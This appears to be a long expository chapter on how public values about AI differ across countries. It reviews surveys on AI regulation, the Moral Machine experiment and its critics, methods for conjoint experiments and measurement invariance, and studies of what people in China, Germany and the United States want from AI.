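| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over companies | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 (n.s.) |
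| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0 (n.s.) | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0 (n.s.) | 1.6 (n.s.) | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3 (n.s.) | 10.5 | −4.0 |

The Chinese preference for safety had a p-value of 0.072. If the Chinese public had no preference, about 7% of such surveys would still show a gap at least this large. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 2.7 points, and the top of that range is only about an eighth of Germany's figure. Lundgren and Tallberg write that people in all seven countries put safety first, which overstates the results for China and India. Without the weights that correct for under-represented groups, both countries' results are statistically significant but still small.

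The Chinese public agreed more strongly than any other that AI needs regulation, with an average of 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, so the low Chinese figure does not mean that people there oppose it. India had the lowest average, 4.8, which is still above the midpoint.

The experiment has some weaknesses. "People's safety against AI harms" is hard to vote against, and respondents weren't told how much it would reduce jobs or growth, or raise prices. The online panels also included few less-educated people in Britain, India and South Africa, so some respondents' answers there were counted up to seventeen times. Inattention seems less of a problem, because the roughly 61% of respondents who passed a demanding attention check had slightly stronger preferences than everyone else.

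### How well the policies fit

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that policy and public opinion are badly mismatched. They estimated support for all eight combinations of the three features. The most popular combined safety, government authority and international rules, which they consider close to the EU's AI Act. The least popular combined innovation, company authority and national rules, which they consider close to the American approach.

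That approach is unpopular with Americans too. The combined estimates for American respondents suggest they would choose a European-type proposal about 60% of the time and an American-type proposal about 40%. So policy in the United States does not match public opinion, at least on the questions in this survey.

China's policy is closer to what its own public wants. Lundgren and Tallberg say that it departs from what citizens want on international rules and, to some extent, on safety, but they compare it with the combined preferences of all seven countries. Chinese respondents wanted national rules and strong government authority, and they hardly distinguished between safety and innovation. By the same calculation, they would choose a policy like China's, which favours innovation under national government control, 57% of the time, compared with 58% for the most popular alternative. The EU's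 policy is an even better match for public preferences in Germany, the only member state in the survey. Germans would choose a proposal of the European type about 65% of the time, more than any of the other seven combinations.

Whether policies track opinion is less clear. Germans care more about safety relative to innovation than Americans do, and the EU has the stricter law, as the claim predicts. But Americans care far more about safety relative to innovation than the Chinese do, yet China has binding national rules for chatbots and the United States does not. Britain has the strongest preference for safety of all but has no general AI law.

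Timing is also a problem for the claim that national AI policies reflect public values. The World Values Survey shows that values change slowly, but American AI policy reversed within two years. Voters had elected a new president in that time, but few of them were voting about AI. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI seven months after Germans had shown a 21-point preference for safety. This is limited evidence against the claim, because the EU delayed the duties rather than repealing them, and Germany is only one of 27 member states.

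Policies might instead reflect the values of the people who make them. Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 respondents who had high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs with 6,446 who had none of these. The elite group's preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker, which might help explain why governments favour innovation more than the public does. But its preference for government over company rules was 8.6 points stronger, so elite opinion cannot explain why American policy leaves so much to companies. This comparison was also exploratory, as the researchers had not preregistered it.

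The results may reflect different beliefs about AI rather than different values, since two peoples with the same values can want different laws if they disagree about the facts. People wanted safety more if they thought AI was risky or unpredictable, or expected it to harm them personally. Whether they were on the political left or right made little difference. Chinese respondents were the most optimistic about AI, so they may care about safety as much as Germans do but expect less harm.

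Lundgren and Tallberg expect opinion on AI to shift as people experience its effects, and they point out that support for nuclear power has changed sharply after major events. A developer fitting an AI system to China who concluded from the table that users there put little value on safety could therefore be badly wrong about what they would want after an accident.

### Privacy and social credit: differences that people assume

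Much of the debate does not draw on opinion data. People often argue that China regulates data privacy loosely because Chinese culture values privacy less. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues object that those who say this rarely offer evidence about either China's values or its regulations.

They point out that Chinese authorities investigated 683 apps in 2019 and banned 100 of them over their handling of users' data. In 2021 China adopted a general data protection law, when the United States had no federal equivalent. The law restrains companies much more than it restrains the state, so it does not show that Chinese citizens have more privacy than Americans. But it is hard to reconcile with the simple claim that China has weak privacy rules because its public is indifferent.

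The contrast also treats the West as one culture, although Europe and the United States differ considerably in how they understand and regulate privacy. Chinese scholars told ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues that people in China often take the United States to represent the whole West.

China's social credit system is an even clearer case. It is a patchwork of separate schemes, according to research that ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues collected, although Western journalists and politicians have described it as a single score for each of 1.4 billion citizens and as proof that Chinese values are profoundly different. Financial institutions issue most of the actual scores, and many of the government's measures target fraud and corruption in local government. Some components, such as blacklists and widespread surveillance, also exist in democracies. These facts don't make the system harmless, but they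 remove much of the evidence for a clash of values, because many people elsewhere also want corrupt officials punished.

In a 2019 article, the political scientist Genia Kostka reported that about 80% of Chinese respondents to an online survey approved of social credit systems. But in a later experiment by Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022), Chinese students became less supportive when they learned that the state could use the system for repression, so their earlier approval had depended partly on not knowing this. A government that controls what people hear about a policy can therefore produce some of the agreement that it then cites as national values.

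### Other explanations for the differences

Policy can also shape public opinion without censorship. People may come to see existing rules as normal, or mostly hear their own government's arguments for them. Chinese respondents' preference for national rules and government authority could be a cause of Chinese policy, a result of it, or both. The experiment surveyed each person only once, so its results cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

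Economic interests are a simpler explanation for much of what governments do. In November 2025, seventeen of the twenty most valuable AI companies were American, according to Yang. Strict rules would cost American companies a great deal, while in Europe much of the burden falls on foreign suppliers. Interests also help to explain the EU's delay. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) notes that talk of "simplification", "burden reduction" and "protecting Europe's competitiveness" surrounded the amendment, although Raposo thinks the changes were mostly cosmetic. Public values explain the new ban on intimate deepfakes better than commercial interests do, because few large companies stand to lose from it and most people find the practice repugnant.

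Some governments lack the means to regulate as they would like. The EU's high-risk rules depend on technical standards, and European standards bodies missed their deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, lists this as one reason the rules were delayed. By then, only one of the standards had come out. If a region as rich as the EU struggles to put its AI law into practice, poorer countries will find it harder still. Zambia, for example, has no full AI strategy and concentrates on teaching public servants to use AI.

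Living under a weak state may also change what people want. In Brazil, people slightly preferred rules written by companies, and in South Africa they showed no clear preference for government. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people turn to private rules when they doubt the state can regulate a complex technology. Brazilians might trust companies no more than Germans do, but expect even less from their government.

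Rivalry between states may matter most for the two leading AI powers. China's 2017 plan called AI a new focus of international competition, and the American order of 2019 tied leadership in AI to national security. The Chinese and American publics were the only ones in the survey that did not favour international rules. Their governments may be following public opinion, but it is at least as likely that leading in AI makes both governments and citizens reluctant to accept limits, in which case opinion and policy agree without either causing the other.

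Finally, governments copy each other. *Unpacking the 'AI wardrobe'*, by a team at George Mason University, describes a computer analysis that identified topics in AI policies from more than 70 countries by finding words that tend to occur together. The policies fell into groups: one for the EU, one for East Asia, one for English-speaking and Commonwealth countries, and one that joined Spain and Portugal with Latin America.

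Shared values could explain these groups, since countries with a common language and history often have similar values. But some of the similarities look like borrowing. Spain organized its plan around broad objectives called *ejes*, and some Latin American plans adopted the same structure. The team also met Spanish officials at an AI conference with representatives of several Latin American and Caribbean states. A Latin American government may adopt a Spanish plan because it suits its people, or just to save time.

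### What data would separate the explanations

Seven countries and one survey are not enough to separate all these explanations. Researchers would need to measure what each country's rules require, how well officials enforce them, and what people thought before and after the rules were introduced. The table shows which comparisons would help most.

| Explanation | What should predict a country's rules | A useful comparison |
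|---|---|---|
| Public values | Opinion before the rules existed | Countries with similar wealth, government and industry but different publics |
| Economic interests | The size and lobbying of AI companies | One country before and after it gains a large AI industry |
| State capacity | Budgets, inspectors and technical standards | Laws on paper compared with laws in force |
| Rivalry | A country's position in AI and its fear of rivals | Rules on military AI compared with rules on AI in schools |
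| Copying | The wording and dates of other countries' policies | Countries that share a language but differ in values |
| Policy shaping opinion | Nothing about the rules, but later changes in opinion | The same people surveyed before and after a new law |

Surveys should also ask separately what people value and what they expect AI to do. Otherwise a country where people fear AI will look like one where people care more about safety. The questions should mention trade-offs too, because someone who supports safety in general may reconsider if it means waiting two more years for a better cancer test.

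Some countries' AI policies are also not independent of each other. The 27 members of the EU share one AI Act, so treating them as 27 separate cases would greatly exaggerate the evidence. Counting countries that copied a neighbour's plan as separate cases creates the same problem. There may be too few independent national policies for a regression that includes opinion, wealth, regime type and industry together.

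Comparing American states may be a better test than comparing countries. The states share a federal government and the same position in the race with China, so these factors cannot explain why one state regulates AI and another does not. They differ in public opinion, wealth and the number of AI companies, all of which researchers can measure. California would need separate treatment because so much of the industry is there. If states where people worry more about AI pass stricter laws, after allowing for wealth, industry and the party in power, that would be good evidence that opinion influences AI policy. It would not show that differences between China, Europe and the United States have the same cause.

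## How experiments measure moral differences between countries

A country's AI laws may not reflect its people's values, so a developer who wants to know those values has to ask people directly. Ordinary survey questions are of limited use because respondents can approve of everything. Most people would agree that a self-driving car should protect children, obey traffic law and save as many lives as possible. The developer needs to know which of these matters most when the car cannot do them all, and whether the answer differs between countries. Conjoint experiments, such as the seven-country one on AI regulation, measure such priorities by making people choose between alternatives.

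### An invented example with two countries

Suppose researchers show people in countries A and B pairs of pedestrian groups, one young and one old, and ask which group a self-driving car should spare if it must hit one. A computer randomly decides how many people are in each group and whether they are crossing legally, so the young groups are on average no larger or more law-abiding than the old ones. If respondents spare the young groups more often, age must be the reason.

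In country A, people spare the young group in 60% of choices and the old group in 40%. In country B, the figures are 55% and 45%. The average marginal component effect (AMCE) of age is the difference between the two percentages, averaged over all the other features, such as group size. It is 0.20 in A and 0.10 in B. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai note that researchers often focus on the AMCE when they analyse conjoint experiments.

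The gap between the countries is 0.10, but some of it could be luck. Suppose each country's data contain 2,000 young groups and 2,000 old ones. The standard error, which is the typical size of a chance error, can be worked out in three steps:

1. For a share p of n choices, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). In country A this is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 2,000) = 0.011 for each age group.
2. The AMCE is the difference between two such shares, so its standard error is √(0.011² + 0.011²), or about 0.0155. Country B's is about 0.0157.
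3. The standard error of the gap between the countries is √(0.0155² + 0.0157²) = 0.022.

A gap of 0.10 is 4.5 standard errors, which would almost never happen by chance. A gap of 0.03 would be only 1.4 standard errors, and a gap at least that large would appear about 17% of the time even if the countries did not differ.

This calculation wrongly treats the outcomes for the 4,000 groups in each country as independent. Anyone who spares the young group in a pair sacrifices the old one, so the groups represent only 2,000 decisions. Allowing for this raises the standard error of the gap from 0.022 to 0.031.

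Each person also makes several decisions, and someone who spares the young once will probably do so again. If 200 people in each country made ten choices each, with a correlation of 0.2 between any two choices by one person, the standard error would grow by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.2) = 1.67, to 0.052. The gap of 0.10 would then fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Researchers therefore cluster the errors by respondent, which means they base the standard error on differences between people rather than treating one person's ten answers as if they came from ten people.

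Even a precise AMCE is easy to misread. An effect of 0.20 could mean that everyone in country A spares the young 60% of the time, or that 60% of people always spare the young and 40% always spare the old. In the second case, a car that favoured the young would go against the firm view of 40% of people.

Comparisons can also mislead when a feature has more than two levels, because the result depends on which level is the baseline. Suppose that people in A spare children in 60% of choices, adults in 50% and the elderly in 40%, while people in B spare them in 60%, 60% and 30%. Measured against the elderly, the preference for children is stronger in B (30 percentage points against 20). Measured against adults, it is stronger in A (10 points against zero), even though people in both countries spare children equally often. Studies that compare countries should therefore report the percentages themselves,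 which statisticians call marginal means, as well as the AMCEs.

### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is by far the largest experiment of this kind. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. The website launched in June 2016, and the paper used answers received by December 2017.

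Players saw pictures of a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. It could stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. Each group had one to five members from a cast of twenty, including a doctor, an athlete, a homeless person, a baby in a stroller and a dog. The experiment varied nine factors:

- humans or pets;
- more or fewer lives;
- the young or the old;
- people of higher or lower social status;
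- the fit or the less fit;
- women or men;
- people crossing legally or illegally;
- pedestrians or passengers;
- staying on course or swerving.

Each session had thirteen crashes: two for each of the first six factors and one that was entirely random. The last three factors varied across all thirteen. This allowed about 26 million different crashes, so players hardly ever saw the same one twice.

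Players most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The AMCE of age was 0.49. Because a younger group always faced an older one in these crashes, this means players spared the younger group about 75% of the time. The size of the effect depends on that pairing. If the site had also shown many pairs of the same age, where age cannot affect the choice, the effect would have been about half as large even if players' values were the same. The preference for staying on course was much weaker, at 0.06.

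The result on age conflicts with rules for automated driving that a German ethics commission proposed in 2017, which prohibit any distinction between victims by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues warn that a government that gives children no special status will have to explain itself when a car kills a child, but they don't say that the commission should have followed the public.

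About 490,000 players also answered questions about their age, gender, education, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics changed any effect by as much as 0.1 or reversed its direction.

#### Three clusters of countries

Awad and colleagues calculated nine AMCEs for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 players. They converted each AMCE into a distance from the average country, in standard deviations. A computer then merged the two most similar countries into a group, and kept merging the most similar countries or groups until all of them were joined in a single tree.

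The tree has three main branches. The Western branch contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern branch includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern branch consists of Latin American countries, France and some territories with French links. The preference for the young was weakest in the Eastern group and strongest in the Southern one. Southern players also had a stronger preference for women and fit people than other players did, and a weaker preference for humans over pets. All three groups gave about the same weight to whether people were crossing legally.

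The clusters match cultural groups less closely than these names suggest. Awad and colleagues also cut the tree into nine clusters and compared them with the nine cultural groups on the Inglehart–Welzel map. Under the best one-to-one pairing of clusters with groups, 54% of countries fell in the corresponding group. That is far better than random clusters would do, but one cluster contained the United States and Britain along with Vietnam, Iraq and Bangladesh.

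Measuring in standard deviations also hides how small the differences between countries are. Age effects ranged from roughly 0.4 to 0.6, which means players spared the younger group in about 70% of crashes in the countries with the smallest effect and 80% in those with the largest. A manufacturer that wanted its cars to follow the majority of players in each country could use the same rule on age everywhere.

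#### What goes with the differences

The table gives rank correlations from *The Moral Machine experiment* between countries' choices and other facts about them. A rank correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how similarly two lists order the countries.

| Fact about the country | What its players did more | Correlation | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| More individualist | Spared the larger group | 0.50 | 87 |
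| More individualist | Spared the young | 0.43 | 87 |
| Stronger rule of law | Spared people crossing legally | 0.30 | 122 |
| Higher GDP per person | Spared people crossing legally | 0.34 | 110 |
| More economic inequality | Spared people of higher status | 0.41 | 98 |
| Better health and survival for women relative to men | Spared women | 0.29 | 104 |
| Greater cultural distance from the United States | Chose differently from Americans | 0.49 | 72 |

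The first two results fit common ideas about culture. Individualist cultures stress the value of each person, so the number of people saved matters more, while collectivist cultures stress respect for elders. Cultural distance, in the last row, is how much a country's answers to the World Values Survey differ from Americans' answers. The greater that distance, the more the choices of the country's players differ from those of American players.

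Awad and colleagues take these correlations as a sign that their data are reliable. The correlations are good evidence that the choices contain some information about the players' countries, since pure noise would not correlate with an independent survey. But a correlation of 0.49 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in countries' ranks.

### Objections to the Moral Machine

#### The players chose themselves

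The Moral Machine's players were people who found the website and chose to take part, not a sample drawn by researchers. Most of those who gave their details were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college, and only 27% were women. Awad and colleagues accept that policymakers should not treat the results as the final word, but they argue that the players probably resemble the people who will buy self-driving cars first. They also reweighted the American players to match census figures for age, gender, income and education. This changed the results little, except for the weak preference for pedestrians.

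Reweighting works only if, for example, the 60-year-old women who played think like those who didn't. Comparing countries also requires the same correction everywhere, because a young graduate with a fast connection is more unusual in some countries than in others. Awad and colleagues warn that high-status people may be over-represented among their players, especially in unequal countries. If so, the link between inequality and sparing executives over homeless people may reflect who played the game there rather than what the country values.

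Some countries also had too few players. If 101 people each complete one session, they make about 200 choices about age. The 95% confidence interval for the country's age effect is then about 0.24 wide, which is wider than the range among countries, from 0.4 to 0.6.

#### The game forced a choice

Moral Machine players could not say that the car should ignore age or gender. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) tested how much this mattered by asking 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how cars should be programmed, one feature at a time. Half the participants had to choose which group to save, and their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's. The others could also choose to treat both groups equally, and most did so for nearly every feature. For gender, 87.7% of those who had to choose a group saved women, while 97.9% of those with the third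 option chose equal treatment.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in their *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected to the wording of Bigman and Gray's questions. In the first two options, the car would "kill" someone, while the third referred only to treating lives equally. The third option could have been described just as accurately as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. When Bigman and Gray used more neutral wording in a second study, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. But 92.6% of participants still wanted cars to ignore gender, and 84.7% wanted them to ignore status.

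The reply also included new data from 585,531 players who, after their thirteen crashes, had used sliders to show how much each factor should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. They still favoured humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. For gender, fitness, pedestrians and staying on course, the most common answer was equal treatment, which fits the weak effects in the game. The slider answers clearly conflicted with the game only on social status. Players had tended to save executives over homeless people, but on the sliders most wanted to treat them equally. The slider answers are not independent of the game, because each slider started near the position that the player's choices implied.

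The right method depends on the question. Forced choices show how people rank lives when they must, and can reveal biases that people would disown. Questions that let people choose equal treatment are closer to what a regulator needs to know. Paulo and Bigman later argued that "equal" treatment is also ambiguous and that researchers should ask about impartiality instead. A car could treat two people equally by tossing a coin, by always staying on course or by giving each the same chance of survival.

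If most people in both countries A and B would rather the car ignored age, the difference between 0.20 and 0.10 reflects only their second choice. Bigman and Gray's samples came from two similar countries, so they cannot show whether support for equality varies around the world.

#### Real cars face probabilities

In the game, it was certain who was in front of the car and who would die. *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) defends this as a deliberate simplification, because realistic crashes would mix too many causes to reveal general principles. The paper adds that the same trade-offs arise when a car only shifts small risks between people, for example by driving closer to a cyclist than to a truck. If ordinary cars killed 80 passengers and 20 cyclists, two programs could each cut the total to 20 deaths, one with 15 passengers and 5 cyclists killed and the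 other with 1 passenger and 19 cyclists.

Values can enter even earlier, when the car identifies what it is looking at. Chan, Dardashti and colleagues (2022), in *What Should AI See?*, give the example of a patch in a camera image that has a 60% chance of being street and a 40% chance of being a dog. Standard software picks the likelier answer, street. But suppose that mistaking a dog for street is twice as bad as the reverse. The expected harm of answering "street" is then 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and that of answering "dog" is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the car should act as if it had seen a dog. When Chan and colleagues asked the public how serious such mistakes were, the answers differed by gender and by whether people took the view of a passenger or of someone outside the car.

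A player's view about a death that is certain may not apply to a risk of death. Someone who would save a child over an adult might still object to a car that gives every adult cyclist a little less room. The Moral Machine is therefore a weak basis for programming cars, although it can help researchers choose which trade-offs to study more realistically.

#### Preferences are not norms

The Moral Machine shows what players prefer, which does not settle what cars should do. Kim and colleagues see nothing wrong with summarizing a culture's preferences, but they reject one way of drawing ethical conclusions from them, which is to add up everyone's preferences and call the result the greatest good. They argue that a "utility" estimated from choices measures only what people want, and people may want something out of prejudice. In the utilitarian tradition, utility means something worth having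 for its own sake, such as happiness.

Awad and colleagues largely agree. They think policy experts, not referendums, should settle ethical trade-offs, but that the experts should know what citizens prefer. Experts who can't agree might use public opinion to break a tie, and experts who overrule it should prepare for resistance. This gives the data a modest role and doesn't support building each country's average choices into its cars.

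### Whether a question means the same in both countries

Even with perfect samples, a gap between countries could come from how the questionnaire was translated. The usual safeguard is back-translation, in which one person translates the text, another translates it back, and researchers compare the result with the original. Awad and colleagues did this for nine languages with bilingual native speakers. Back-translation catches mistakes but can miss differences in tone. For example, a Chinese translator may translate "duty to parents" as *xiào*, filial piety, a word that implies praise for whoever fulfils the duty.

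The Moral Machine relied mostly on pictures, and the three clusters barely changed when the analysis left out answers from players who had opened the written descriptions. But the same picture can also mean different things in different countries. In a city where everyone crosses on red, a pedestrian who does so hardly seems like an offender. Players in countries with a weak rule of law might therefore care about law-breaking as much as others do, but see a milder offence in the picture.

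People also have habits of answering that are unrelated to the question, which researchers call response styles. Some tend to agree with any statement, some choose the ends of a scale and others stay near the middle. If one of these habits is more common in one country, it will shift that country's averages. Forced choices avoid these problems because they offer no scale and no statement to agree with, but people can still give the answer they think is respectable or safe.

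They also don't stop careless answers. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, repeated eight prominent conjoint studies and found that much of the variation in people's answers was random noise. Noise can make two identical countries look different. Suppose the true age effect is 0.25 in both A and B, but people pick the wrong group by accident in 10% of choices in A and 30% in B. Each mistake cancels out a correct choice, so the measured effect is the true effect times (1 − 2 × the error rate). The measured effects are then 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 in A and 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10 in B, so mistakes alone could produce the whole gap in the invented example.

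Researchers can detect this by asking people the same question twice. With those error rates, people would repeat their choice 82% of the time in A but only 58% in B. Researchers can use these repeat rates to estimate the error rates and correct the effects.

#### Testing for measurement invariance

To check that a question measures the same thing in each country, statisticians usually model a person's answer as:

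answer = baseline + slope × value + noise

The value is something nobody can observe directly, such as family loyalty. The slope is how strongly the value affects the answer, and the baseline is everything else that raises or lowers answers in that country.

Invariance has three levels, and each allows more comparisons than the one before. At the lowest, the same questions go together in every country, which suggests that people in each have a recognizable version of the value. If the slopes are also equal, researchers can compare relationships, such as whether religious people are more loyal to their families in both countries. They can compare the countries' averages only if the baselines are equal too.

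Public services can shift a country's baseline. If Dutch respondents reject the duty to care for parents partly because they expect a nurse to do it, their baseline is lower, and comparing averages overstates the difference in family loyalty between countries.

To test for invariance, researchers ask several questions about the same value and fit the model to all the countries at once. They then force the slopes to be equal across countries, followed by the baselines, and check whether the model fits much worse. With many countries, the baselines often fail this test. Researchers can then drop the question that causes the failure or compare only the countries that pass. Invariance can't be tested with a single question, so a striking result like the one on care for parents needs support from other questions.

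### Separating culture from wealth and institutions

A real difference in people's judgements may still have little to do with culture. As with AI readiness, wealth could explain much of what looks like an effect of individualism, and so could strong courts. In the Moral Machine data, GDP per person predicts people's preference for sparing the law-abiding slightly better than the rule of law does. *The Moral Machine experiment* controls for several such factors in regressions, and its main results hold. But it does not claim to identify the causes, and a hundred or so countries with overlapping histories are too few to separate them.

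These correlations can be misleading, as one of the study's own findings shows. Awad and colleagues measured each population's genetic distance from that of the United States, using genes that have no effect on behaviour and only indicate how long ago populations separated. This distance had a correlation of 0.58 with differences in moral choices, higher than the 0.49 for cultural distance, though the two figures come from different sets of countries. Since these genes cannot influence moral choices, the correlation must come from other things that related populations share, such as religion, language, wealth or laws. The correlation with cultural distance may also come from a mix of such things.

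Comparisons within a country can help separate the effects of culture from those of institutions. German-speaking and French-speaking Swiss live under the same federal laws and have similar incomes, so a moral difference between them is more likely to be cultural. Researchers can also vary the institutions inside the experiment. In the eldest child's case, they could tell half the respondents that the parents can get free home care and the other half that they can't. If Chinese and Dutch people disagree only when there is no home care, the assistant needs accurate information about local services more than local values.

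### A sound study for one application

Suppose a company wants to know whether its assistant's default advice to the eldest child with the job offer abroad should differ between China, Germany and the Netherlands.

The sample should come from population registers or random addresses, with a loaned tablet for anyone who is not online. It should include enough migrants and minorities to report their answers separately, and the study should record who already uses AI assistants. In each country, 1,500 people would make eight choices each, and any one feature would differ in about half the pairs. If one person's choices have a correlation of 0.2 with each other, as before, the standard error of a gap between two countries is about 0.023. The study would then have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.065.

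Teams in all three countries should write the scenarios together, from questions that users have really asked, so that no country's version is the original. Each scenario would offer two pieces of advice that differ at random in several ways:

- whether the advice starts from the child's wishes or the parents' needs;
- whether it recommends a decision or only sets out the options;
- whether it mentions what relatives will think.

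The circumstances should vary too, including the availability of home care, the number of siblings and the chance that the parents' health will get worse. Respondents also need a third option, that the assistant should ask what matters to the user before it advises. Those who choose it would then say which advice they would prefer if the assistant could not ask.

In a pretest, about twenty people in each country would explain the scenarios and the advice in their own words, and the teams would rewrite whatever people understood differently. Bilingual volunteers would see the text in one of their two languages, chosen at random. If their answers depended on the language, the wording would be at fault. A larger pilot would test whether a short set of questions on family duty measures the same thing in each country, a property called invariance. Participants would also see one pair twice, to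 measure how inconsistent their answers are. This takes only one extra task per person, according to *Correct Measurement-Error Bias*, a guide to the projoint software for such experiments.

The researchers should publish their analysis plan before they collect the main data. They would cluster standard errors by respondent, report marginal means and correct for noise separately in each country. They would also set some respondents aside and count how many would get the advice they prefer under three policies: one default everywhere, a default for each country, and a default that depends on the user's answer to one question.

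This last check matters because a clear gap between countries does not by itself justify tailoring. In the invented example, A and B differ by 0.10, but a rule that favours the young matches most choices in both countries (60% in A and 55% in B). Tailoring the default makes sense only if the most popular answer differs between countries.

The study would support national defaults if most Chinese respondents wanted advice that starts from the parents' needs and most Dutch respondents wanted the opposite, even when both had been told that home care was free. Any of these results would count against them:

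- The same advice is the most popular in all three countries, even if the margins differ.
- The countries disagree only when home care is unavailable.
- National defaults give the preferred advice to hardly more people than the best single default does. The company should fix the smallest worthwhile gain in advance, at perhaps five people in a hundred.
- One question to the user predicts the preferred advice better than the user's country does.
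- Most people in every country want the assistant to ask before it advises.

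## What people in different countries want from AI applications

People's general values only roughly predict what they want from AI. Someone who puts family first might like an assistant that behaves like a relative, or might want to keep AI out of family life. Designers therefore need evidence about people's preferences for AI specifically.

Researchers have asked people what they would like AI to be, had them rate AI systems and their outputs, and observed how they treat machines when money is at stake. Stated wishes are the easiest of these to collect but the least reliable guide to what people will use. With all three methods, differences between countries may come from wealth or familiarity with AI rather than from values.

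### Control and connection

In the most direct study of people's wishes for AI, *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue that European Americans tend to see themselves as separate from their surroundings and in control of them, while Chinese people tend to see themselves as connected to their surroundings and influenced by them. If people think of AI as part of their surroundings, European Americans should want to control it, and Chinese people should be more open to AI that influences them. Ge and colleagues expected African Americans, who know both outlooks well, to fall in between.

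They first checked the premise by asking 373 people to choose among seven pictures of a person and an environment influencing each other. As predicted, Chinese respondents wanted the environment to have more influence over the person than either American group did.

The main survey covered 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people, recruited online. Each read about one of six imaginary future systems, such as an AI that manages a home, teaches students or protects wildlife. They rated how important it was for people to control what the AI does and to have a sense of connection with it. They also made nine choices between a more passive and a more active AI. Ge and colleagues combined these choices into a score from 1 (always passive) to 2 (always active). The last column of the table gives the share of the variation that lies between the groups.

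| Measure | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese | Share between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (1–5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 | 5% |
| Importance of connection (1–5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 | 17% |
| Preference for an active AI (1–2) | 1.24 | 1.36 | 1.68 | 33% |

Of the three groups, Chinese respondents cared most about connection and least about control, while European Americans showed the reverse pattern. African Americans' averages fell between the other two groups' on connection, active AI and control, but on control they did not differ significantly from European Americans.

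Chinese respondents cared about both connection and control, rating the two almost equally and well above the midpoint. Their ratings also overlapped with those of European Americans. If the ratings followed bell curves, a random Chinese respondent would care more about connection than a random European American about 79% of the time, and the European American would care more about control about 65% of the time.

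The choices between passive and active AI produced the widest gaps. An AI with feelings appealed to 82% of the Chinese respondents and 24% of the European Americans. An AI that both gives people care and needs it from them appealed to 59% and 17%, respectively.

Familiarity with AI does not seem to explain these differences. The Chinese respondents were less familiar with AI, younger and more often male, but the gaps hardly changed when Ge and colleagues adjusted for all three. They also adjusted for income, but measured it on a separate scale for each country, so the adjustment compares people at similar positions within their own society and does not account for differences in national wealth. The comparison between African and European Americans avoids this problem because both groups live in the same rich country, and they still differed on connection after the adjustment for income.

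The samples were small, and the questions were new. Ge and colleagues say that the measures need more testing and that they do not know whether the preferences predict how people use AI. For example, someone who likes the idea of an AI with feelings may find it tiresome to use one to control their heating.

### Risks and benefits in Germany and China

In *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 52 people in Germany and 60 in China to rate statements about AI in ten years' time, for example that it will carry out medical diagnoses or decide who gets a loan. Each participant saw 15 of the 71 statements and rated how likely, risky and beneficial each development was, and how good or bad it would be overall.

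On a scale from −100 to 100, the average overall verdict was 20 in China and −12 in Germany. The Chinese participants saw less risk (4, compared with 18 in Germany) and more benefit (22, compared with 7). The two groups did not differ significantly in how likely they thought the developments were.

Despite their caution, the Germans gave perceived benefit about twice as much weight as perceived risk in their verdicts across the 71 statements (coefficients of 0.72 and −0.34). The Chinese participants gave the two about equal weight (0.48 and −0.46). A designer who looked only at the averages might fill the German version of a product with reassurances about safety, when a clearer benefit might persuade more Germans.

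The results for individual applications are too unreliable to use. Each person rated only 15 statements, so only about a dozen people in each country rated any given statement. In one such result, the German participants thought an AI that increases social justice would be riskier than one that determines warfare.

Brauner and colleagues recruited through their own social networks, so both groups were young and highly educated. They did not measure income or experience with AI, and either could contribute to the gap. The Germans scored higher on readiness to use new technology, so a general dislike of technology is unlikely to explain it. Brauner and colleagues suspect that trust in government makes Chinese people more optimistic, but they did not test this. They also cite a much larger survey of 20 countries by S. Wang (2025), in which age, gender and education were the main explanations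 for attitudes to AI.

### Surveys of many countries

Large polls from 2026 find a similar contrast between regions. In a Gallup survey of 37 countries, positive feelings about AI were more common than negative ones in 34, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that Western countries nevertheless had high levels of worry. Ipsos' 32-country *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited on average, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous.

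The Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) also covers 37 countries, but its results sound gloomier. The two polls are compatible, because a person can enjoy using AI and still expect it to destroy jobs. Results also depend on whether people have a neutral option, as in the Moral Machine. When Pew Research Center (2025) let people in 25 countries say they were equally concerned and excited, a median of 42% chose that answer, while 34% were mainly concerned and 16% mainly excited.

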